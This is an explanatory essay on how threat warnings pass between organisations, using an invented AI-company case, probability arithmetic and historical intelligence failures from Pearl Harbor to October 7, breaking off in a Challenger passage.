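# Sharing threat information between organisations, and whether warnings reach those who can act

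## What has to happen between noticing a threat and acting on it?

Threat information sharing is the exchange, between organisations, of knowledge about who or what may cause harm, how, and to whom. Intelligence agencies, banks, hospitals and power companies do it, and companies that develop artificial intelligence have begun to. The aim is to get a warning (information that a harm is coming or possible) to somebody who can prevent or reduce it. Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, point out that the term covers many different activities, and that policymakers and company representatives often discussed sharing as if it were a cure-all. Sharing helps only if each of a series of smaller, mostly routine steps succeeds.

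In an invented case, an analyst at an AI company notices that a customer has spent a week asking the company's chatbot about the control software for a particular water pump, and has pasted in the login page of a small town's water utility. She thinks this looks like preparation for an attack and tells her manager, who agrees. The company's lawyers take nine days to decide what the company may disclose about a customer. The notice then goes to the contact address on the utility's website, which belongs to an engineer who retired in the spring. When somebody shuts off the pumps two days later, nobody at the utility knows about the warning, although everyone involved at the AI company believes the company gave it.

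### Seven steps

For the warning to have saved the pumps, seven things had to happen.

1. Somebody notices the threat. This fails when nobody is looking, and also when the evidence sits in a log that nobody opens. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advise organisations to search their own systems for threat information that they collect and store but do not regularly review.

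2. Somebody recognises it as a threat. A week of questions about a pump could come from a student or a maintenance contractor. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, a study of warnings about violent conflict, argue for separating signs and indications from actual warnings. The customer's questions are a sign. They become a warning only when the analyst draws a conclusion from them and tells someone.

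3. Somebody escalates it, that is, passes the concern up or across the organisation to a person with authority to act. An employee may not know whom to tell, or may expect trouble for telling. She may also work in a silo, a unit whose information does not routinely leave it because of rules, incentives, technology or habit.

4. Somebody clears it for release. Lawyers, security officers and executives can each say no, or say yes too late. Johnson and colleagues accept limits that protect legitimate business, legal or privacy interests, but warn that arbitrary ones make the information less useful and less timely.

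5. The warning reaches a person who can use it, in time and in a form that she can read. A government may classify the contents, for example, and Johnson and colleagues note that clearances cost companies time and money and that many companies employ foreign citizens who cannot hold one.

6. The recipient believes it. She has to judge whether the information is correct and whether the threat is relevant to her organisation, often with little to go on except the sender's name.

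7. Somebody acts. This takes authority, staff, and some idea of what to do. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, puts part of the burden on the sender: experts who want decision-makers to listen should spell out the consequences that they expect and recommend something that the reader can actually do. "Suspicious activity concerning pumps" leaves the utility's manager to work out the rest. "Turn off remote login tonight" doesn't.

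Researchers disagree about how much the recipient is to blame when a warning fails. Meyer and Otto complain that research on conflict prevention puts too much weight on political will and treats the warning as unproblematic. Giuliano Di Baldassarre, who studies natural disasters, goes further in Uppsala University's *Researchers want to change the way we warn about natural disasters*, saying, "In practice, a warning that fails to lead to action is a failure." That seems a bit too strong as a general rule, since a utility that checks a notice, finds that it owns none of the affected pumps and does nothing has handled the warning well. For threats that turn out to be real, the standard is useful because sending a warning doesn't count as success unless it leads to action.

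### Three failures that look alike from outside

Often somebody did share the information before a disaster, even though people ask afterwards why nobody did. In the invented case, the warning was sent but reached the wrong person. The pumps would also have stopped if the lawyers had never finished their review and the company had never sent the warning, or if the utility's current manager had opened it and taken it for a sales pitch. Newspapers could run the same headline in all three cases.

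Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A legal duty to share would have made the hesitant company send its notice, but it would not have fixed the dead mailbox. That requires an up-to-date list of contacts. A recipient who doesn't believe a warning needs to hear it from someone she already knows, or to see evidence she can check herself. Sending her more notices may make her less likely to believe them.

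The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, a chapter in the US inquiry's report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, describes several ways information failed to arrive. Sometimes an agency held information that others could have obtained by asking, but nobody asked. Sometimes an agency distributed information only inside a restricted channel, and sometimes somebody asked but the holder could not share it. Better-argued warnings would not have helped in any of these cases, because disbelief was not the problem.

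The Commission found the need-to-know rule behind all of them. NIST's glossary defines need-to-know as a decision by a holder of official information that another person requires that specific information to carry out official duties. The rule limits leaks, but its weakness, according to the Commission, is that it assumes the holder can tell in advance who will need the information. The AI company's lawyers may not know which of a utility's contractors looks after the pumps.

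The Commission also thought that "information sharing" was too narrow a label for what had gone wrong. In each of its examples, nobody was firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw on intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and track progress. This is a failure at the seventh step, and it can happen even when the other six go perfectly, because everyone who reads and believes the warning may assume that someone else is responsible for acting on it.

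### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that each of the seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, and that success at one has no bearing on success at the next. The 90% is an assumption, not a measurement. The chance that a warning ends in action is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

An organisation that succeeds at each of the seven steps 90% of the time still loses more than half of its warnings, because only 0.9⁷, or 48%, get through all seven. Perfecting one step raises that figure only to 0.9⁶, or 53%, while improving every step to 95% raises it to 70%. For nine warnings in ten to end in action, each step would have to succeed about 98.5% of the time.

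This counts against reforms that focus on only one step, but only where the steps are about equally good. If six steps each work 90% of the time and clearance for release works 30% of the time, 16% of warnings end in action. Raising clearance to 90% triples that to 48%. It is therefore useful to find out which step is weakest before spending money on improvements.

In practice, the steps are not independent, and improving one can make another worse. Johnson and colleagues give the example of anonymity. An organisation will release more if nobody can trace the information back to it, but recipients have less confidence in an unknown source and cannot tell whether two anonymous reports come from two observers or one. If removing the sender's name raised the chance that a warning is cleared for release from 90% to 98%, but lowered the chance that it is believed from 90% to 80%, overall success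 would fall slightly, from 48% to 46%.

A clear threat tends to pass every step, while an ambiguous one is less likely to pass at each. Suppose there are seven steps, and half of all warnings are clear and pass each step 99% of the time, while the other half are ambiguous and pass 81% of the time. The average chance per step is still 90%, but 58% of warnings get through, compared with 48% if every warning had a 90% chance at each step. Of the clear warnings, 93% end in action, compared with 23% of the ambiguous ones. New kinds of threat are likely to be ambiguous, so warnings about them are less likely to end in action.

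A warning can also travel by more than one route. If two independent routes each have a 48% chance of working, there is a 73% chance that at least one works. The second route doesn't help if both end at the retired engineer's mailbox.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People use several terms interchangeably for the movement of threat information. For AI, the clearest attempt to separate them is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body that runs a voluntary sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper distinguishes the three activities as follows.

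| | Timing | Direction | Participants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, usually before harm | Several ways | Companies, researchers, governments | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event, within a set period | One way, usually from company to authority | Reporting companies, regulators, oversight bodies | Awareness and oversight |
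| Incident response | Immediately, once somebody has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Internal teams, affected parties, outside help where needed | Containing the harm and repairing it |

In the invented case, the AI company's notice to the utility is information sharing. If the utility later tells a regulator that an intruder stopped its pumps, that is incident reporting. Locking the intruder out and restarting the pumps is incident response. Filing a report on time would not have kept the water running, and the Forum rightly insists that having a mechanism for receiving reports is not the same as being able to act on them.

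The boundary between sharing and reporting is harder to draw. A reporting threshold is the test that determines whether an organisation must report an event. Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, may fall below it and still carry the most useful lessons. The Frontier Model Forum would leave such lesser events to voluntary channels, and in slides for a NIST workshop that same month it described itself as having no part in mandatory incident reporting. It argues that very broad duties produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that companies will say less in a sharing forum if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. Both arguments are plausible, but they also suit the Forum's members, which are among the companies that reporting laws would bind. A regulator might reply that it needs to hear about precisely the near misses that companies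 would be allowed to keep quiet about.

### Who tells whom

Many of the methods for sharing threat information come from computer security, where the basic unit is the indicator. Johnson and colleagues define an indicator as a technical artefact or observation which suggests that an attack is imminent or under way, or that an intruder may already have got in. Examples include the address of a server that an attacker controls and the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organisations can search their own systems for these indicators. Threat intelligence is analysed information about who may cause harm, how, and against whom, with enough context for somebody to make a decision.

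*Introduction to Information Sharing* (2016), a guide for organisations that set up sharing groups, lists peer-to-peer, hub-and-spoke and hybrid models. In the peer-to-peer model, organisations share information directly with one another. This is quick between people who trust each other, but it scales badly because twenty organisations need 190 separate relationships to connect them all. It also leaves out any organisation that the others don't know.

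With a clearinghouse, a central body that receives, checks and redistributes threat information, the same twenty need only one relationship each. Many industries have their own, known as an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. An article in HSToday, a homeland-security publication, describes how such a hub analyses what members send in, adds context, removes names where necessary and passes the result on. The article criticises the model for imposing a one-size-fits-all approach. A hub also adds a step at which a warning can stop. An eighth step that works 90% of the time would cut the 48% to 43%, and to make up that loss the hub would have to raise the chance that the recipient believes the warning from 90% to 100%. The main advantage of a hub is that it can send a single notice to every member at once.

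The 9/11 Commission preferred a different remedy for government agencies, in which each agency would keep its own database but let officials elsewhere search it, with controls on access and a record of who had looked at what. Agencies would then not have to guess in advance who needed a piece of information, though officials would still have to think of searching for it.

Information can also go to an authority, such as a regulator or a security agency. Unlike a peer, it may have the power to inspect or issue orders, but what it learns does not automatically reach other organisations facing the same threat.

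Voluntary schemes often rely on a safe harbour, which protects those who share or report in good faith from legal liability or penalty. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) contains one, which dates from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private entity for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator, provided that it followed the Act's rules. This makes it easier to clear information for release, but the section creates no duty to share information, or to warn others or act on what one receives. Under a neighbouring provision, published on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, the Act cannot be read as allowing federal bodies to demand information. As of early November 2026, Congress had extended the Act only to December 11, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber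 Sharing Law Extension*, and a renewal to 2035 was in a defence bill that the Senate had not begun to debate.

A second American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, will require operators of essential services to report cyber incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (September 2026). One security executive put the number of organisations affected at about 316,000. The requirement takes effect only when the agency publishes its final rules, and the agency had already missed deadlines in October 2025 and May 2026.

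### What it costs to share too much

One risk of sharing all threat information is that some of it will leak. Johnson and colleagues point out that security logs can reveal how an organisation defends itself, and an attacker who learns this may change methods or pick another target. Careless disclosure can also spoil a police investigation, or tip off the operators of a criminal network shortly before the authorities take it down.

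False alarms and overload are harder to see because they cause problems at the receiving end. In an invented example, a group of companies faces 100 real threats in a month and sends a central desk 200 reports, 90 of which concern real threats. The desk can read 500 reports a month, so it reads them all. The companies then lower their threshold for reporting so that they miss fewer threats. They now report 99 of the 100 threats, but they send 2,000 reports in total. The desk can still read only 500, and if it can't tell which ones matter, it will find about 25 of the real threats instead of 90.

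Automatic sorting would ease this only if it could separate real threats from doubtful ones, which was the difficulty in the first place. Washington had a similar problem after 2001. The 9/11 Commission found officials so anxious to avoid repeating old mistakes that they circulated practically every reported threat, "however dubious", even to the President. The White House's national security staff had grown by half, but its members still spent their days in meetings and sifting the latest threat reports, which left less time to advise the President on larger policy questions.

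## Why did warnings in armed forces and intelligence agencies fail to reach decision-makers?

Surprise attacks are the best-documented cases of failed warnings, because governments hold inquiries into them and sometimes open the files decades later. Before each of the four attacks described here, somebody in the victim's armed forces or intelligence services knew a good deal about what was coming. Sometimes the information never left the office that first had it, and sometimes it reached a person with the power to act, who did not believe it.

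### Pearl Harbor, 1941

By 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. To keep Japan from finding out, the army and navy showed the decrypts only to a small circle in Washington, which did not include the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short. In October the codebreakers translated a message in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each, but nobody sent the translation to Kimmel or Short.

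Washington did warn both men in late November that war might be close, but the navy's message listed likely targets in Southeast Asia. Short thought sabotage was the main danger. He parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them, which also made them easier to bomb.

Shortly after 7 a.m. on December 7, 1941, two privates at a radar station on the northern tip of Oahu saw a large formation of aircraft approaching and telephoned the information centre. The lieutenant on duty was new to the work and knew that American bombers were due from California, so he told the privates not to worry. The attack began less than an hour later. In Washington, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had read a decrypt suggesting that something would happen at 1 p.m., soon after dawn in Hawaii. He wrote a warning to the Pacific commanders. The army's radio link to Hawaii was down,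 so the message went by commercial telegraph, and General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, received it after the bombing.

These warnings failed for unrelated reasons. Secrecy held back the harbour request, a plausible mistake led to the radar report being dismissed, and a slow telegraph delayed Marshall's message. *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (Wohlstetter, 1962) became the standard account of how they fit together. It separates signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere. Several government agencies each held some of the signals, but nobody at the centre had put them together. Bureaucracy slowed some signals, secrecy rules blocked others, and the rest were mixed in with reports of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

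Some of the noise was true. Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Hawaii, so officers who had expected a southward attack had read their evidence correctly and still missed Hawaii. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, blamed "a poverty of expectations" more than a lack of skill in reading signals, because people had prepared for the dangers they were used to thinking about.

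### Israel, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would attack only when it had the air power to take on Israel's air force, and that Syria would attack only if Egypt did. This assumption became known as "the concept". Egypt had not upgraded its air force, so military intelligence concluded that war was not imminent, and officers then ignored evidence to the contrary, as Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* describes.

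Some of that evidence came from Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer at Southern Command, which faced Egypt. On October 1 and 3, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents indicating that Egypt was preparing for war. Gedalia did not pass them to headquarters.

Shortly before the 1973 war, Aviezer Ya'ari, who headed the Syrian division in military intelligence, went around the chain of command to tell Northern Command that he thought an October war was likely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, his superior called him in and told him that he was not there to pass on his personal assessments. Other officers who heard about this would have expected a similar reprimand if they did the same.

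Evidence from the top of the chain suggests that passing Siman-Tov's papers upward would not have been enough to make Israel ready. Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, the head of signals intelligence, told the official inquiry that the army already had enough information, in quantity and quality, to give warning in time. He saw "no justification for us to have been surprised", according to declassified testimony reported by Cohen (2014). Major General Eli Zeira, who ran military intelligence, did not lack reports, but he was confident that he knew what they meant. He had some reason for this confidence, because that spring the army had partly mobilised against an attack he had said was unlikely, and the attack did not come.

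Zeira's confidence also limited what Israel could find out. Israel had secret "special means" for tapping into Arab military communications, controlled by Colonel Menahem Digli. Digli testified that in the week before the war he asked two or three times a day to switch them on, and that Zeira refused each time, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. He did not claim to have known that war was coming, only that the situation was unusual and called for the fullest use of the equipment, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* suggests that Zeira may have misled the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, when Dayan asked about the devices. If Dayan thought that they were on, he would have been reassured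 when no warning came from them.

The Agranat Commission (1974), led by the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, found that the high command and the political leadership began to expect all-out war only in the early hours of October 6. They expected it at 6 p.m., but it began four hours earlier. The commission placed the main responsibility on Zeira and his principal assistant. The war killed 2,656 Israelis.

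### September 11, 2001

Top US officials had heard that al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's organisation, was planning something. Between January 20 and September 10, 2001, the President's daily intelligence briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. One, on August 6, was titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". But the reports gave few details of time, place, method or target, and most pointed to attacks overseas. Analysts and field agents lower down had details that might have helped, but they did not connect their own cases to the warnings their superiors were reading.

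The best of these leads concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers. In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, but then lost track of him. The following happened over the next 20 months.

| Date | Who knew what | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | The CIA knew that Mihdhar held a US visa | It did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist |
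| March 2000 | The CIA received a cable with the news that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January | Several people opened the cable and none acted on it |
| January 2001 | An informant was 90% sure that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American warship *Cole* | The FBI's main investigators in the *Cole* case did not learn of this until after September 11 |
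| May 15, 2001 | Two CIA officials reread the old cables | Neither checked whether the men were in the United States |
| June 11, 2001 | A CIA analyst at a meeting with FBI agents in New York knew about the visa and about Hazmi's flight | Nobody asked him, and he did not volunteer it |
| August 21–24, 2001 | An FBI analyst working at the CIA found the March 2000 cable and had both men put on the watchlist | Mihdhar had already re-entered the country on July 4 |
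| August 28, 2001 | FBI headquarters asked its New York office to find Mihdhar | The request bore the label "Routine", which gave the office 30 days |

Ill will between the agencies explains less of these failures than one might expect. The informant who recognised Khallad worked jointly for the FBI and the CIA. The FBI agent on the scene did not understand the informant's languages, and the CIA officer, who was the agent's friend, usually had no time to translate. The agent later received the reports that the CIA distributed to other agencies, but the identification of Khallad appeared only in the CIA's internal reports, which he could not see.

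Legal restrictions, and misunderstandings of them, also hindered the search for Mihdhar in August. A set of restrictions known as "the wall" kept information from intelligence investigations away from criminal investigators and prosecutors. When an FBI agent on the *Cole* case read the request to find Mihdhar and wanted to help, an analyst at headquarters told him that the wall barred him from seeing it and that he had to destroy his copy. The agent replied that "someday someone will die". The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case, and the National Security Agency had already approved sharing its information with him. Instead, the search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on September 11.

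Two other leads concerned flight schools. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote in a memo to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools, and recommended compiling a list of the schools and checking visa applicants. The managers he addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York agents who received it took no action. The agent mainly worried that somebody would put a bomb on an aircraft, and did not predict suicide pilots.

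In August the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he knew little about flying. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought they could not show the link to a foreign power that the law required for an intelligence warrant. A Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop somebody from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, and an agent at headquarters replied that this was not going to happen. On August 23 the director of the CIA, George Tenet, heard about Moussaoui in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it an FBI matter and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director had heard about the case.

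Information that could have settled the argument existed elsewhere. American officials had asked the British government for help in August, but the British had not given the request priority among their many other terrorism inquiries. Two days after the attacks, the British obtained intelligence that Moussaoui had been at an al-Qaeda training camp, and passed it on the same day. A convicted terrorist already cooperating with American investigators also turned out to recognise Moussaoui from the camps.

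The Commission did not believe that prompt action on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. It thought investigators might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, who were using their real names, but only with luck as well as skill, even if the search had begun on August 23. An arrest could have derailed the plan. This is the strongest evidence in any of the four cases that sharing one fact early enough might have prevented an attack. The fact, which the CIA had 20 months in advance, was that a known suspect held a US visa.

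### October 7, 2023

Hamas fighters from Gaza killed more than 1,200 people in southern Israel and kidnapped 251, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Israeli intelligence had held a version of the attack plan since 2018 and a more detailed one since May 2022. The plan, which became known as "Jericho Wall", was to overrun the army division on the Gaza border and attack nearby communities and bases.

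Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes several failures to pass on the plan or information about it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, says that he learned of it only in late October 2023, although he had earlier headed both military intelligence and Southern Command. When he visited Southern Command in January 2023, no officer mentioned it. Some senior officers who read the plan in the final year did not know that its core was already five years old. People familiar with the discussions told Ynet that Southern Command might have requested and received more troops if those officers had known.

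But many senior officers had read the plan, and most took it for a guide to building up Hamas's forces, something the group might attempt one day. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and took no new measures. A Southern Command conference document of roughly 60 pages gave one page to the possibility of a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". In the command's most extreme scenario, several dozen attackers came through at six to eight points. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* gives the army's later count for October 7 as about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence.

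An analyst in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, disagreed with the prevailing view. Shortly before the attack, the analyst, known publicly as "V.", emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior intelligence officers to argue that Hamas had practised the plan and could carry it out on command, and that it was time to warn the country. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to V.'s warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

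The soldiers who watched the border through surveillance equipment, many of them young women, had also reported preparations for a large attack. Hamas killed many of these soldiers on October 7. Both V. and the soldiers had given warnings more than once, as a warning system requires of junior staff. Hanauer and Connell, writing for an American defence research institute, argue that a rigid hierarchy led officers to stifle dissent, especially from female soldiers and analysts. They also found that intelligence moved through informal channels, so reports often did not reach other agencies or higher levels.

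The night before the 7 October attack, at least five unusual signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command. They included Hamas fighters activating dozens of Israeli SIM cards, movements among its rocket and anti-tank units, and commanders going underground. The army sent a drone to check whether Muhammad Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, had entered his emergency command centre, but it could not confirm that he had. Fabian reports in *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* that some of the signs had occurred several times before and that others had innocent explanations. Other indications suggested that Hamas was operating as usual. Ynet's *October 7* adds that officers judged the signs one at a time and found an explanation for each.

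A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 1,000, and that each sign is three times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. A single sign then raises the chance to only about 0.3%, and an officer who looks at each sign alone will reasonably dismiss all five. If the signs are independent, however, their weights multiply:

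3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

Odds of 1 to 999 become 243 to 999, a chance of about 20%. Few governments would call up an army for that, but most commanders would want to be woken. The result depends heavily on the signs being independent. If one Hamas exercise could produce all five, they would be worth little more than a single sign, and the evidence of routine activity would lower the chance again.

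The army concluded that if top officers had seen the full picture, they might have raised the alert for a limited attack, though not for all-out war. The offices of the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the defence minister received word of the developments during the night, but the military secretaries did not wake either minister.

The Israeli army published its main findings on the Hamas attack in February 2025. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) quotes a military official who spoke of a "complete failure". *The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) counts 77 reports by 238 investigators, but notes the criticism that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself. The army closed these inquiries on October 4, 2026. Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate of appreciation and condemned "the suppression of critical thinking",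 according to *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (JNS, 2026).

A separate panel on the handling of Jericho Wall, led by retired general Roni Numa, had still published nothing that month, ten months after its appointment. A former army investigator complained about this in Srugim's *The Senior Security Official Drops a Bombshell* (2026), a Hebrew news report. The panel can examine only military officials. No independent state commission existed by November 2026, when JNS's *Oct. 7 was ‘preventable failure,’ but there was ‘absolutely no betrayal’* reported that the High Court had given the government until January 15, 2027, to explain how it would investigate. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, Helm (2026) reports that critics fear the delay will lead to lost evidence and muddled testimony.

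Until such an inquiry takes place, the evidence of what politicians knew will remain much weaker than the evidence of what officers knew. News' *Netanyahu blocking inquiry into Oct. 7 events, says former Israeli intelligence officer* (2026) relays two press reports. In one, unnamed security officials say that Netanyahu received warnings of a possible attack and did not share them with the intelligence agencies. According to the other, Egypt's intelligence chief secretly visited Israel 11 days before the attack to warn about it. Neither report has official confirmation. If the claim about Netanyahu is true, warnings also failed to pass from politicians down to the intelligence agencies.

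### Would better sharing have been enough?

Hanauer and Connell argue that in 2001 American agencies failed to connect the information they held, whereas in 2023 Israeli leaders refused to see connections that analysts had already made for them. Much of this is right, but the two cases were more alike than it suggests. FBI headquarters heard the Minneapolis office's theory in 2001 and rejected it, and nobody told the Israeli chief of staff in 2023 that the plan existed.

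The cases probably differ in how much the recipient would have had to change her mind. An FBI agent who learned that Mihdhar had a visa would have looked for him without needing to revise any theory about al-Qaeda. Halevi would have had to accept that Hamas wanted a war, when the army, the security services and the government all thought otherwise. If his staff had briefed him on Jericho Wall, they would most likely have briefed him on the reassuring interpretation too. Sharing information helps much less when it contradicts what the recipient already believes than when it fits.

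In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that no reorganisation could prevent such failures, because evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and reforms made after the last disaster weaken over time. He attributed the major failures more to the psychology of leaders than to analysts missing relevant data. Leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so he considered intelligence failure inseparable from policy failure. He was also sceptical of the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis or appointing a devil's advocate, because leaders have too little time for some and others create new problems while solving old ones.

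Israel's record since then fits Betts's argument that intelligence failures are inevitable. The Center for Israel Education (2025) compared the army's findings about 2023 with the Agranat Commission's and found three in common: underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs, and being unprepared. Shortly before the attack, the army tried a standard remedy by setting up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but at the end of September 2023 they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas's leader was not seeking escalation. Still, failure in general can be inevitable while many particular failures, such as leaving a suspect off a watchlist, are avoidable.

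Another weakness of studies of disasters is that they leave out attacks that were stopped. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (Dahl, 2013), by a retired navy intelligence officer, compares failures with successes, including Pearl Harbor and the battle of Midway six months later. Dahl finds that analysts presented information about a Japanese carrier attack in both cases, but the commanders before Pearl Harbor were not receptive, while Admiral Chester Nimitz listened before Midway. He concludes that better analysis and more imagination matter less than people think, and that success requires precise tactical intelligence, meaning information about a specific attack, and leaders willing to act on it.

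Dahl's account explains why the many reports in the summer of 2001 achieved so little within the United States: almost none contained anything that an airport could use. It also helps explain the response to Jericho Wall, which showed in detail how Hamas might attack but not when. The two conditions are connected, though, because leaders who do not believe in a threat will not devote much effort or money to looking for it. Zeira kept the listening devices off because he did not expect a war, so he never received the tactical intelligence that might have changed his mind. Israel moved intelligence resources away from Gaza for much the same reason.

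Warnings are easier to recognise after an attack, when everybody knows which reports mattered. Two days before the 1973 war, at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know that war was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Israeli analysts listening to most of those officers would have heard only preparations for an exercise. Even a correct general warning can leave room for surprise. CIA's *Strategic Warning* cites the Normandy landings in 1944, which the Germans fully expected but were still unprepared for.

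Hindsight also makes false alarms easy to overlook. In late June 2001 the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, wrote that a major attack was likely in July. The United States had put troops in six countries on their highest alert and moved its fleet out of port in Bahrain. July passed without an attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that applies decision analysis to Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's central problem as a choice between raising the alarm now on weak evidence and waiting to learn more at the risk of being late.

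If, to use invented numbers again, being ready for a real attack prevents 50 times as much loss as a full alert causes, the alert is justified whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 50, or 2%. But if an army goes on alert every time the chance reaches 2%, no attack will follow 49 times out of 50. Even though each alert was the right decision, its soldiers will have stopped taking alerts seriously long before the attack comes. *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (SKMurphy, 2018) quotes Schelling's observation that people tend not to rise to the occasion until they are sure that it is the occasion, "which is usually too late".

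### From "need to know" to "need to share"

The US government's response to September 11 concentrated on sharing information. In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which eased restrictions on sharing between intelligence officers and criminal investigators. The 9/11 Commission proposed replacing the need-to-know culture with one of "need-to-share", and a 2004 law followed much of its advice. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies and gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies would work on the same information. It also told the President to build a system for sharing terrorism information across the government.

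These changes addressed what had gone wrong in the search for Mihdhar, but they also gave many more people access to secrets. If each person with access to a database has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1% with 1,000 readers and over 99% with 500,000. The 1 in 100,000 rate is made up, but no plausible amount of vetting would offset a 500-fold increase in readers.

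The State Department had made many of its diplomatic cables available on a secret military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them, along with military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to WikiLeaks. The authorities found out only because Manning described the copying to an acquaintance online, who reported it. The State Department then cut the military network off from its cable database, so people who had used the cables properly also lost access through that network.

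Manning's case suggests that the government extended access faster than it built the controls and search records the Commission wanted alongside it. This supports better monitoring more than a return to need-to-know.

In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to a chat group on Discord. His access came more from his job maintaining computer systems than from any policy of sharing information. People who do that work can often see far more than their duties require. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he had no reason to read, and that some had deliberately not told security officials everything they knew.

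## Why do warnings stop inside companies and public bodies?

Some of Teixeira's colleagues knew that something was wrong and kept part of what they knew to themselves. Employees of companies and civilian agencies also withhold information, but in a large organisation a warning can still go unheeded when people share what they know. Engineers argued openly about the faults that destroyed two space shuttles, and one committee after another at General Motors considered a dangerous ignition switch.

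### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and the night had been freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against the launch the evening before. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that they had not known of these objections.

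NASA had four levels of shuttle management. Contractors such as Thiokol were at Level IV, and the managers of individual parts, such as the boosters, were at Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, was at Level I. When Thiokol first raised concerns about the cold on a conference call that afternoon, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall centre thought Aldrich should hear about it, but the deputy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell Aldrich.

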